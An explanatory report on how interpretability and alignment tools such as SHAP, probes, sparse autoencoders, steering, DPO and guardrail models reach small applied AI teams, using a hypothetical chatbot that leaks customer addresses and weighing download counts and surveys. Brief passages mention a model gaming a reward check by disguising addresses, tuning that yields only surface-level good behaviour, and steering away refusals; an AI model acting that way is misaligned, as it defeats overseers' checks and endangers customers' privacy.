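# How Alignment and Interpretability Tools Reach Small Applied AI Teams

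## The tools and the teams that might use them

A large language model produces text one piece at a time by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. People can learn very little by reading these numbers directly, so they have developed two kinds of tools. Interpretability tools help them work out what a model computes as it produces an output. Alignment tools help them make a model behave as they intend, or check that it does.

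Most of these tools come from universities, specialist institutes and frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models). These organizations give away much of the code, so in principle small applied teams can use the same tools. A small applied team here means one to fifty people who build a product on AI models and have no research group of their own.

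A hypothetical five-person company sells an assistant to online furniture shops, which use it to answer customers' questions. When a shopper writes in, the company's software looks up order records that seem relevant, adds them to the prompt (the text sent to the model) along with instructions, and sends the model's reply to the shopper. The reply is nearly always fine, but occasionally it includes a customer's home address when the shopper has typed only an order number. The team wants to know why this happens. They also want to stop it, which is a separate problem and may have a different answer.

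In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, the security researcher Fowler describes finding three publicly accessible databases with about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, including chat transcripts and customers' names and addresses. Ordinary database security prevents that sort of leak, and no tool for studying or shaping a model would have helped.

### What a team can see of its model

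The company can get its language model in two ways. It can call one over an API, with its software sending text over the internet to the model's owner and receiving text back. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to anybody, and run it on a machine it controls.

A team that uses a model through an API cannot see its weights or how the rest of the system produces its output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. That procedure may include the provider's own instructions, filters, a web search or a second model, and the customer cannot tell which of these affected a given sentence. The provider may also change the model without changing its name. The paper cites a test of recognising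 prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases.

Some APIs return a little more than text. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* describes an option that adds log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word) in the reply, as well as some alternatives to it. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that other providers don't offer log-probabilities. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for the tokens in this reasoning but can see at most a summary of it.

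If the company runs an open-weight model on its own machine, the five can inspect everything the model computes. They can read the full set of probabilities for every next token and record the activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The model version doesn't change until they replace it. The training data is usually unavailable, which is one reason Michaelov and colleagues judge open weights only sometimes sufficient for mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Michaelov and colleagues judge closed models insufficient for this research.

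Model auditors have names for these levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "black-box" for access to inputs and outputs, "grey-box" for limited access to internals such as log-probabilities or some activations, and "white-box" for full access, including gradients and the ability to retrain. With a typical API, the five have black-box access and perhaps a little grey-box access. If they rent an open-weight model from a hosting company that returns only text, they are in the same position, even though the weights are public.

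### Explainability and interpretability

*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, links explainability to why a model made a particular decision and interpretability to how the model functions internally. For the five, explainability means finding out why a particular reply to a shopper contained a particular address, while interpretability means finding out how the model comes to repeat or leave out details from a record. They could explain a dozen leaks and still be unable to predict the next one.

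In practice, people blur the terms "explainability" and "interpretability". For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten people in industry and five at universities between December 2023 and September 2024. All had experience with explaining language software, and four of the ten in industry worked at a small company or start-up. Seven of the fifteen thought the terms interchangeable, though ten connected explainability with a model's outputs and ten connected interpretability with its internals. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), distinguishes the terms but states that it will use them loosely, as the literature commonly does. So a vendor who promises "explainability" may be offering to explain a model's outputs or its internals, and it is worth asking which.

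### Tools for looking inside

Of these tools, feature attribution probes a model least deeply. It takes a text and the output to be explained, and gives each word a score that estimates how much it contributed to that output. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, work by altering the input. LIME repeatedly removes or changes words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to score each word by its average effect on the result when it is added to different combinations of the other words. A second group of methods uses gradients, and so needs white-box access.

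*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a free software library, gives the example of an emotion classifier that predicts joy for the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" The library scores how much each word contributed to the prediction, and attributes it mostly to "thrilled". Computing such scores typically takes 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which can be done in seconds.

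Each token of a generated reply is a separate prediction, so the user has to pick which one to explain. The five would pick the street name. High scores on a pasted order record would suggest that the address came from the prompt. Low scores across the whole prompt would be more worrying, because the model might have memorised the address from old support chats, if the company had trained it on any. The high scores might also fall on a forgotten instruction to "confirm delivery details", which would be easy to fix. Over an API, the company could do a crude version of this test by hand, deleting one line of the prompt, asking twenty times, and counting the replies that include an address.

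That crude version can miss information that appears more than once in the prompt. If the address is in both the order record and an old email, deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. The standard methods have trouble here too. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, warn that LIME and SHAP often treat input features as independent when in real data they are correlated.

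A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the text or of the model's state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods. A team collects and labels texts, runs them through the model without changing its weights, and saves the activation vector *z* at a chosen layer and position. It then fits the probe, which in its simplest form is *ŷ* = softmax(*Wz*). The probe learns only the matrix *W*, and softmax turns the scores *Wz* into probabilities. For any new text, the probe returns a probability that the property is present. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that simple linear directions of this kind exist for sentiment, truth and refusal, among other things.

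To build a probe, the five would label perhaps several hundred replies as leaking or harmless. The probe could then score each new reply as the model writes it, and their software could hold back the suspicious ones. Rakuten, a large Japanese internet group, uses probes to detect personal information. The five would still not know why the leaks happen. Zhang and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but does not establish that the model uses it.

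A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, need no labels. They address a problem that researchers call superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things and makes little sense on its own. An SAE takes an activation vector *x* and re-expresses it as a much longer list *a*, typically 16 to 128 times as long, in which few entries are active at once. It then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

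*a* = σ(*xW*₁ + *b*₁),  *x̂* = *aW*₂ + *b*₂

Here σ is a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having much active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *a* is the strength of one "feature", and somebody still has to name the features by looking at which texts activate them or which words they promote. Zhang and colleagues show one that is easy to name because it promotes "Food" and "food".

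The five could compare the features active in leaking replies with those active in harmless ones. A feature for street addresses would tell them little they didn't expect. An unexpected feature, such as one for the stock phrases of shipping confirmations, would be more useful because it would suggest that the model leaks when it starts writing that kind of message. They might also find nothing, since the rebuilt vector never quite matches the original and the missing part may be the one involved in the leaks.

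Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The user supplies a vector *v* and a strength α, and the software replaces the activation *x* at some layer with *x* + α*v*. A common way to compute *v* is to average the activations over one set of texts and subtract the average over a contrasting set. For example, adding a refusal vector makes the model start to turn down harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model turn down fewer harmful ones. The weights do not change, so the effect lasts only while the vector is being applied.

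The company would build its vector from replies that withhold personal details and replies that reveal them, and raise α until the leaks stopped. If pushing along the direction changes the leak rate, the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour, which a probe cannot test. Pushing along it would probably have other effects too. For example, the model might refuse to tell a customer where her own sofa is being delivered.

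Circuit analysis is the deepest of these methods and the most laborious. Its aim is to find the subnetwork that produces a given behaviour. The building block is an experiment that swaps internal states between two runs of the model. Zhang and colleagues retell the classic case, in which a model knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experimenters added noise to the words "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" fell. They then restored the clean run's internal states one at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. Two places stood out: feed-forward blocks early in the network, at the words for the landmark, and attention blocks later on, at the final word. (Attention blocks move information between words; feed-forward blocks process each word's position separately.)

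A full circuit analysis does this for the connections between components. Testing every connection separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects first. One method multiplies the difference in the sending component's output between the two runs by the gradient at the receiving component. This ranks all the connections with two forward passes and one backward pass. The result is a sparse map of which components feed into which.

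For the company, the two runs would use a prompt that leaks and a near-copy that does not, perhaps with one line changed. The map would show which components carry the street name from the record into the reply, and where the changed line affects that process. It would hold for those prompts and that way of measuring a leak, but other leaks could take another path.

Newer methods describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train language models to answer plain questions about activation vectors. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation and another to try to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match. The five could ask, in English, what the model was treating the shopper as when it was about to write the address. They should check the answer, because *From Correlation to Cause*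 (2026) reports that such descriptions sometimes make false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate does not fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since extended the method and reduced the number of false claims, but they found that long training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks.

### Tools for shaping and checking behaviour

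Alignment tools ask less of their users, because most of them work without any view of the internals.

Unlike the other tools, preference tuning changes the model's weights. It trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better reply in each pair marked, so that the model more often writes the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form, helped turn raw language models into usable assistants. The company could write several hundred pairs in which the worse reply gives the address and the better one first asks the shopper to prove who they are. It would need an open-weight model or a provider that sells tuning as a service. Sawant and Krejčí caution that this kind of training can produce good behaviour on the surface without any guarantee about what lies underneath. The company's model might still give out an address when a shopper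 phrases the question in a way that the pairs did not cover.

A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or edits them. The simplest version here would search each draft reply for anything shaped like a postcode. That would also block a shop's own address, so the company might instead use an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to classify each reply as safe or leaking. Either version works with any model, closed or open, because it needs only text. The company could use the log of blocked replies to count the leaks the guardrail caught, but not the ones it missed. Providers of closed models often have their own filters, which Michaelov and colleagues describe as generally undocumented, so the assistant may already have guardrails that the company doesn't know about.

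A behavioural evaluation is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. The company might write 300 conversations in which a stranger tries to get an address, and count how many succeed. Suppose six succeed at first and none do after a change to the instructions. That is progress, but zero leaks in 300 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and a busy shop may have thousands of chats a week. The result also applies only to the version of the model tested. A company using an API would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updated the model, even if the provider didn't announce the update.

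### Who makes the tools, and for whom

The design of these tools reflects their origins. LIME and SHAP came out of the University of Washington in 2016 and 2017, before today's kind of chatbot existed. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda first developed TransformerLens, a widely used free library for recording and altering activations, because standard machine learning software is better suited to training models than to studying their internals. The library that Poché and colleagues describe comes mainly from research institutes in Toulouse, with contributors from the aerospace firm Thales Avionics, among others. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained large sparse autoencoders on their own models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights outsiders cannot download.

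These makers mostly have other researchers in mind. Huang and colleagues mapped existing interfaces for working with a model's internals and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve lay users. Engineers on a small product team are neither. They can install a library and run the examples, but studying a model's internals isn't part of anyone's job.

Small applied teams also vary a lot. The four people from small firms and start-ups whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed worked for an AI consultancy in Ireland, a software company in Germany, a cybersecurity company in Pakistan and a research and development start-up in Bangladesh. Three were data scientists and one was a machine learning engineer, and they had two to five and a half years' experience with language software. A team that builds on somebody else's API can ship a product without employing anyone with that background.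 In the company of five, two people write code, and neither has ever trained a model.

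## What counts as adoption, and how much of it there is

Suppose one of the two programmers at the furniture-shop company installs SHAP to look into the leaked addresses. Her download adds one to SHAP's public count. She might run it twice and go back to reading logs, or she might come to rely on it, and people would use the word "adoption" for both. It helps to split the word into steps:

1. Download: a copy of the software reaches one of the team's machines.
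2. Trial: somebody runs it on a model or text that matters to the team and looks at the result.
3. Use in development: the team uses it while building or fixing the product.
4. Use in a running product: it works on real customers' traffic.
5. Continued use that changes decisions: the team keeps using it, and would act differently depending on the result.

Downloading a tool takes seconds, but keeping it in a running product requires someone to maintain it, pay for its computing time and fix it when it breaks. The last step uses the word "would" because a monitor that has never raised an alarm still qualifies if the team would act on one.

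### Cases that test the definition

Automated downloads of a package are not evidence that a team uses it. Many software teams have a server that rebuilds and tests their product whenever somebody changes the code, which is called continuous integration (CI). The server often starts from an empty machine and downloads every package on the project's list. If someone added SHAP to that list for an experiment two years ago and nobody removed it, the server of a team that makes twenty changes a day will download it about 400 times a month, even if nobody has used it since.

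If a data scientist at a start-up trains a sparse autoencoder on the company's model, describes the result in a workshop paper and moves on, that is a trial. It becomes use in development only if the company applies something she found to the product. Outsiders are likely to overrate such projects, because people publish papers about them but seldom write about routine debugging.

Or the programmer might spend one afternoon with SHAP, find that a forgotten instruction causes the leaks, delete it, and never open the library again. She used the tool only once, in development, but it fixed the problem. So the steps measure how much a team depends on a tool, not how much the tool helped.

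A monitor that a vendor builds and runs is harder to classify. The test is whether the customer sees the results and can act on them. Suppose the company that hosts the five's model starts running a probe on every reply and blocks the ones that contain personal data. The vendor has adopted probes, but the five haven't downloaded or tried anything and may not know the probe exists, so it makes more sense to say that they buy a service with a probe in it. If the vendor sends them the alerts and they rewrite their prompt after a week with many alerts, they are using the probe's results to make decisions, even though they never downloaded or tried a probe.

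A download, then, is neither necessary for adoption nor enough for it. Unfortunately it is also the step that is easiest to count.

### Stars, citations and downloads

A star on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, is a one-click bookmark. Around April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, a page in an index of open-source packages, listed two libraries for training sparse autoencoders. SAELens and dictionary-learning had similar numbers of stars, 313 and 253, but SAELens had 16,800 downloads in the previous month and dictionary-learning had 194. The download comparison is somewhat unfair to dictionary-learning, because its only packaged version was two months old and researchers can copy code straight from GitHub without adding to the download count.

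Citations are also a flawed measure of adoption, because they count any paper that mentions a tool, even to criticise it, and most people who write papers don't build products.

The most careful work on cleaning up download counts covers models, not tools. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

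Even after this, models from before 2023 looked implausibly popular, because old software keeps downloading them automatically. For instance, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models efficiently, download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore estimated real popularity by counting only downloads of models that were less than a year old when downloaded.

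Outsiders can't easily copy this method for interpretability libraries. The study's team included several Hugging Face employees and used internal data that is more precise than the public counts. The one-year rule would also make no sense for libraries, because it would remove every library as old as SHAP from the record.

Most of the libraries that matter here are Python packages, which programmers usually install from a registry called PyPI. PyPI's download counts are inflated for several known reasons. Some organisations keep a mirror, a full copy of the registry, which downloads every new version of every package. PyPI Stats, a site that charts downloads, leaves known mirrors out of its breakdowns because they are not end users. According to the site, mirror traffic jumps with each new release of a package. SAELens, for example, had 239 releases by May 2026.

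Analysts can also filter the records by installer. In an example from the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the testing tool pytest had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, 24.3 million of them through pip, the usual installer. But build servers use pip too, so the filter does not separate people from machines.

Installing one package can also install others that it depends on. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* lists 203 packages that depend on SHAP, and anyone who installs one of those may download SHAP without having heard of it. AI agents may also download libraries that their users never chose by name. For example, Nous Research's *Saelens* describes an optional skill for the company's Hermes agent that relies on SAELens and TransformerLens.

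Lifetime totals are an even worse measure of adoption. The library *transformers-interpret*, which explains the outputs of language models, has passed a million downloads, but only 4,498 of them came in the last 30 days, according to its pepy.tech page. The page's breakdown by version implies roughly 42,000 downloads over the last quarter, nearly all of them before the last month. The drop could mean that thousands of users left at once, or that somebody switched off a large automated build system.

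### What the current figures can show

Those warnings apply to the figures below for four libraries. SHAP had 12,311,483 downloads in 30 days and 25,076 stars, according to a download leaderboard's page for *shap* from about May 2026. The weekly figures for the other three come from the package-tracking site DepScope, on its pages *transformer-lens* (2026), *sae-lens* (2026) and *nnsight* (2026). The earlier readings come from ClickPy's *shap*, the Ecosyste.ms list that included SAELens, and Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight*. The table converts monthly figures to weekly ones.

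| Library | What it is for | Downloads a week, March to May 2026 | Earlier reading, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature attribution | about 2,870,000 | about 1,750,000 (around spring 2025) |
| TransformerLens | Recording and altering activations | 19,350 | none found |
| SAELens | Training and analysing sparse autoencoders | 18,241 | about 3,900 (around April 2025) |
| nnsight | Reading and altering a model's internals | 6,807 | about 700 (around mid-2024) |

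SHAP has roughly 150 times as many downloads as TransformerLens. Automated downloads probably inflate SHAP's count more, since so many packages depend on it, so the ratio of users could be quite different. SHAP very likely still has more users.

However, SHAP's lead in downloads does not show that it leads in explaining language models, because it works with any machine learning model. The project's description starts with models that predict house prices from a table of figures, for which SHAP has a fast exact algorithm. The count does not distinguish a bank that scores loan applications from a start-up that runs a chatbot, so there is no way to tell how many of the 12 million downloads involve text.

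The three libraries for working with model internals have far fewer downloads, and their counts overlap. SAELens depends on TransformerLens, so a fresh installation of SAELens normally downloads both. In the extreme case, more than 18,000 of TransformerLens's 19,350 weekly downloads could come from SAELens installations. These counts could also come from a small number of users, since about 180 projects with the build habits described above, at 100 downloads a week each, would account for every download of SAELens.

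The growth is probably real in some form. SAELens's count rose more than fourfold in about a year, and nnsight's rose nearly tenfold in a little under two. More researchers, build servers, agents, or companies could each explain that. The maintainers' project description in PyPI's *SAE Lens* opens by stating that the library exists to help researchers. None of these counts records who the user works for, so they don't show how many small applied teams use the tools, if any.

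### Fifteen people who had used explanation tools

Interviews get closer to what people do. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts; 14 were interested, and a referral brought the total to 15. They defined an expert as someone with two years' work in explainable language software, and they excluded candidates with no background in explainability or interpretability. This probably ruled out people who had looked at SHAP once and decided against it, as well as people who had never heard of it.

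All fifteen had used SHAP or LIME, with eight naming SHAP-based methods and seven naming LIME. On these counts, nobody had used both, although the paper's wording allows for it. Six had also used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, and three mentioned other methods (attention scores, explainable word embeddings and decision trees). Nobody in the tally had used probes, sparse autoencoders, steering or circuit analysis.

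The score of fifteen out of fifteen shows which methods people use once they have decided to explain a model. It can't be used to estimate how common these methods are, because of how Dhaini and colleagues chose their interviewees.

Only four of the fifteen thought their methods were sufficient for their goals. Dhaini and colleagues do not break this down by employer, so those four could include all, some or none of the four people from small firms and start-ups.

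The paper also gives two different counts of its industry interviewees, ten in the table of interviewees and nine in the limitations section. The start-up in Bangladesh may account for the difference, since the table describes it as an R&D lab. If so, the small-company group shrinks to three. Dhaini and colleagues label employers as small, medium or large without giving headcounts, so even these three may not all fit the definition of a small applied team.

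In the paper's table of motives, three of the four people from small companies wanted explanations at least partly to debug a model, compared with only one of the other eleven. Most of the rest wanted to justify a model's outputs to users, clients or regulators. The paper's text attributes debugging to a few more people at medium-sized and large companies, so the contrast is weaker than the table suggests. With only four people from small companies, it may also be chance. But it would make sense, because the person who explains the model in a small company is often the one who has to fix it.

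One of the three, the data scientist at the Irish consultancy, also had a commercial reason. Some clients, such as doctors, were afraid to deploy a model without explanations for its predictions, and providing them helped to reassure these clients. This is a real use, but it doesn't quite fit any of the five steps, because the explanations helped to close a sale and what the clients did with them afterwards is unknown.

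Of the fifteen, seven had worked on projects where explainability was a main requirement, five had treated it as an extra feature, and for three it was neither. The clearest case of explanation inside a delivered system came from a data scientist at a large order and delivery platform, who described a project with medical data whose users insisted on it. This case shows that explainability does get used in products, but a large company's experience is little help in predicting what a company of five would do.

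Another problem is that most of the work the interviewees described was classification, such as detecting hate speech, matching résumés to jobs or flagging misinformation. A classifier gives one answer, and SHAP or LIME can score how much each input word contributed to it, but the furniture assistant writes whole replies. Dhaini and colleagues think SHAP and LIME need too much computation and memory to apply directly to large language models, and they expected practitioners to switch to other methods as they adopted these models. The interviews ended in September 2024, so they mostly describe practice before that change.

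### A survey of 43 researchers and practitioners

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Position*, a position paper at the July 2026 meeting of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They asked 43 people with experience of explainability methods about a recent project. Two thirds were academics, and nine (21%) worked in industry.

The headline percentages exclude nine respondents who had used only inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly. Of the remaining 34, only six worked in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues report respondents' affiliation, years of experience and research area, but not the size of their employers, so the sample may include no one from a small applied team.

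Of all 43 respondents, 24 (56%) had worked with feature attribution and four (9%) with mechanistic interpretability. Another ten had worked with concept-based explanations, which in the paper include sparse autoencoders, so more than four may have looked inside a model. The question covered methods that people had used or studied, so an academic who compared versions of SHAP for a paper counts the same as an engineer who used it to fix a product.

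The same paper shows how badly publications predict use. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. When they checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. The comparison with their survey looks like this:

| Topic | Share of 617 papers | Share of 43 survey respondents |
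|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders | 31% | 23% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 9% |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 56% |

The respondents reported feature attribution six times as often as mechanistic interpretability, though someone judging by the papers would think the two equally common. Most of the respondents were academics, so the gap is presumably wider in companies that build products.

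This is partly because people choose what is readily available. Of the 34, who could give several reasons, 53% had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and only 29% because it had rigorous research behind it. So SHAP is popular partly because it is already popular, and a newer method has to be easy to install and well explained before its merits matter much.

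It is less clear whether the explanations changed anything. Moshkovitz and colleagues begin by claiming that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them. Their own 34 respondents were more positive. 44% thought the method had helped significantly with their goals and 32% thought it had helped moderately, though 38% had trouble fitting it into their existing workflow. Both accounts could be true, since an explanation can help somebody understand a dataset without becoming part of a routine.

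The survey can't settle the matter, because its questions did not cover whether people still used the tool or what they had last changed because of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. About a quarter of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct, so "helped significantly" is a weaker endorsement than it sounds.

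### The Vector Institute's case studies

The white paper by Ramachandram and colleagues draws on case studies in finance, healthcare, telecommunications, infrastructure, education and human resources. The cases came from applied work that the Vector Institute ran with Canadian industry. Because the organisations experimented with interpretability alongside a research institute, the cases are better evidence of what happens when people try the tools than of how many try them unprompted. Ramachandram and colleagues sort the cases by sector, not by size of organisation, and nothing in them can be attributed to a small team.

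Many of the projects used SHAP and LIME. In fraud detection and credit scoring, SHAP gave detailed scores, but they were often unstable on complex or unbalanced data. Some teams did better with models that are transparent by design, such as explainable boosting machines, which make a prediction by adding up separate, readable contributions from each input. These models sometimes predicted slightly less well, but people without technical training found them easier to follow. They may be the most practical form of interpretability for a team that scores transactions. They do not help the furniture company, because nobody knows how to build a chatbot that way.

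Several projects did involve language models, including the open-weight models Llama, Falcon and Mistral. The projects covered résumé screening, a banking chatbot's replies and reading scanned documents. The teams scored individual tokens and altered the inputs to see what changed, much as the five might do with their leaking prompt. This gave them partial insight into why the models produced their outputs. SHAP and LIME often gave inconsistent results on large language models, and the results changed with the settings.

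The infrastructure projects show that a tool can work well in development but be too slow or too costly to run on all the data in a product. Teams that monitored sensor data used transparent models to get clearer accounts of what had caused a fault, but they struggled with the volume of data when they tried to build explanations into real-time monitoring.

### How far each kind of tool has got

Teams clearly use feature attribution during development, and at least three people at small firms or start-ups had used it in their projects by September 2024. Some larger organisations also use it in running products, especially where clients or regulators expect explanations. The evidence is much weaker for small teams whose product is a chatbot or writing assistant, because most documented use involves classifiers and tabular data, and experience with generated text is recent and mixed. There is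 no evidence from any date that small teams keep using attribution and change decisions because of it.

Outside research, the evidence that mechanistic methods have been adopted is mostly limited to downloads and trials. Rakuten's probes are an exception, but they did not come from a small team. None of the four interviewees from small firms had used these methods.

Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if one small firm in five had used mechanistic methods, four people picked at random would include no users about 41% of the time. Dhaini and colleagues instead looked for people with a background in explainability, who should be more likely than most to have tried such methods, so finding no users among them is stronger evidence of low use than the same result from a random sample. Downloads of SAELens have risen severalfold since early 2025, by which time the interviews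 were over. Use of mechanistic methods in small product teams was probably rare in 2024, but these sources can't show whether it is still as rare at the end of 2026.

Download counts and interviews would also miss monitoring run by a vendor. A small team that acts on alerts from a probe at its model host adds nothing to the downloads of TransformerLens, and it would quite likely answer "none" if an interviewer asked which interpretability methods it used.

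## Alignment tools in ordinary product work

All small teams have to get a model to behave acceptably before they ship it, though they may rarely look inside it. Free software can help them change, filter or test a model's behaviour. Somewhat more evidence exists about how product teams do this work than about interpretability, though little of it comes from small teams.

### Preference tuning in a few lines of code

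For years, preference tuning meant reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is laborious. A lab fine-tuned a model on good example replies, asked people to compare pairs of replies, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scored new replies from the first model, and the lab adjusted the first model's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. This last stage was often unstable.

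Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Suppose *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. The model π that strikes the best balance gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

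*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can afford to compute it. But it is the same for all replies to one prompt. The usual model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, puts the chance that a person prefers the better reply *y*⁺ to the worse reply *y*⁻ at σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Only the difference between the rewards matters, so *Z* cancels. That leaves a loss that ordinary training software can minimise, averaged over all the pairs:

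loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. In one of the furniture company's pairs, a shopper who has typed only an order number asks where the order is going. The better reply asks for the email address on the order, and the worse one gives the street. Any exact reply is very improbable, so logarithms are easier to work with. If the original model gives the better reply a log-probability of −40 and the worse one −38, the worse one is about seven times as likely. Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms in the formula are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69.

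After some training, the better reply has risen to −35 and the worse one has fallen to −48. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 1.5, and the loss is 0.20. The better reply is now more than 400,000 times as likely as the worse one. DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model still ranks it, so this pair's influence on further training has dropped, with its weight falling from 0.5 to 0.18. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

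A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. With β = 0.5, the same changes would give 7.5 inside σ and a loss of almost zero, so training would have nearly stopped adjusting for this pair long before the changes became this large.

The loss can mislead a beginner because it depends only on the gap between the two replies. It would also be 0.20 if the better reply had fallen by 5 and the worse one by 20. Both replies would then be less likely than before, and the model would more often write something the pair doesn't cover. The five would have to read fresh replies after training to check for this, because the loss alone wouldn't show it.

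They would not have to program any of this. TRL, a free library from Hugging Face, includes a DPO trainer, and a basic script looks roughly like this:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import DPOTrainer

pairs = load_dataset("json", data_files="pairs.jsonl", split="train")
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="name-of-open-weight-model", train_dataset=pairs)
trainer.train()
```

Each line of the data file holds a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the TRL library runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) and is downloaded 3 million times a month, more than 30 times as often as TransformerLens. Two other tuning tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, build on TRL and have thousands of users between them.

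TRL's download count is weak evidence of DPO use, because downloads don't always lead to use and the library covers more than 75 training methods. Hugging Face acknowledges that most deployments are private and hard to measure. Newer methods have partly brought back reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the answer. The company could reward replies that contain no address, though the model might then learn to write addresses in a form that the check misses.

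Most product teams probably don't tune model weights at all. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, drew on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems. It found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of tuning weights. Its headline figures do not separate small companies from large ones, but a small team has even more reason to try new instructions first, since it can test them in minutes.

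### Guardrail models

A team can filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, was the first widely known open model for this. *Defensive M2S* (2026), a paper on more efficient guardrails, credits it with pioneering the fine-tuning of language models to classify both prompts and replies. The first version of Llama Guard covered six categories of harm.

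Llama Guard 3 checks messages for fourteen categories of harmful content, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. *Llama Guard* documents a wrapper from the software company Mozilla.ai that lets developers run the model with one function call. The developer passes in the user's message and, optionally, the assistant's reply. The wrapper puts them into a template that lists the categories, and the model writes "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories violated. In Mozilla.ai's tests, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.8% of the requests in XSTest and 12.6% of those in OR-Bench, two collections of harmless requests that sound harmful. A furniture shop would presumably see fewer false alarms, since its customers seldom ask anything that sounds dangerous.

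Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also checks images, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. Several later guardrails let developers define their own categories or explain their verdicts. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists these features:

| Guardrail | Year | Parameters | Custom categories | Explains its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 1 or 8 billion | no | no |
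| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | no | no |
| NemotronGuard | 2025 | 8 billion | yes | no |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 billion | yes | yes |
| Octopus | 2026 | 14 billion | no | yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | yes | yes |

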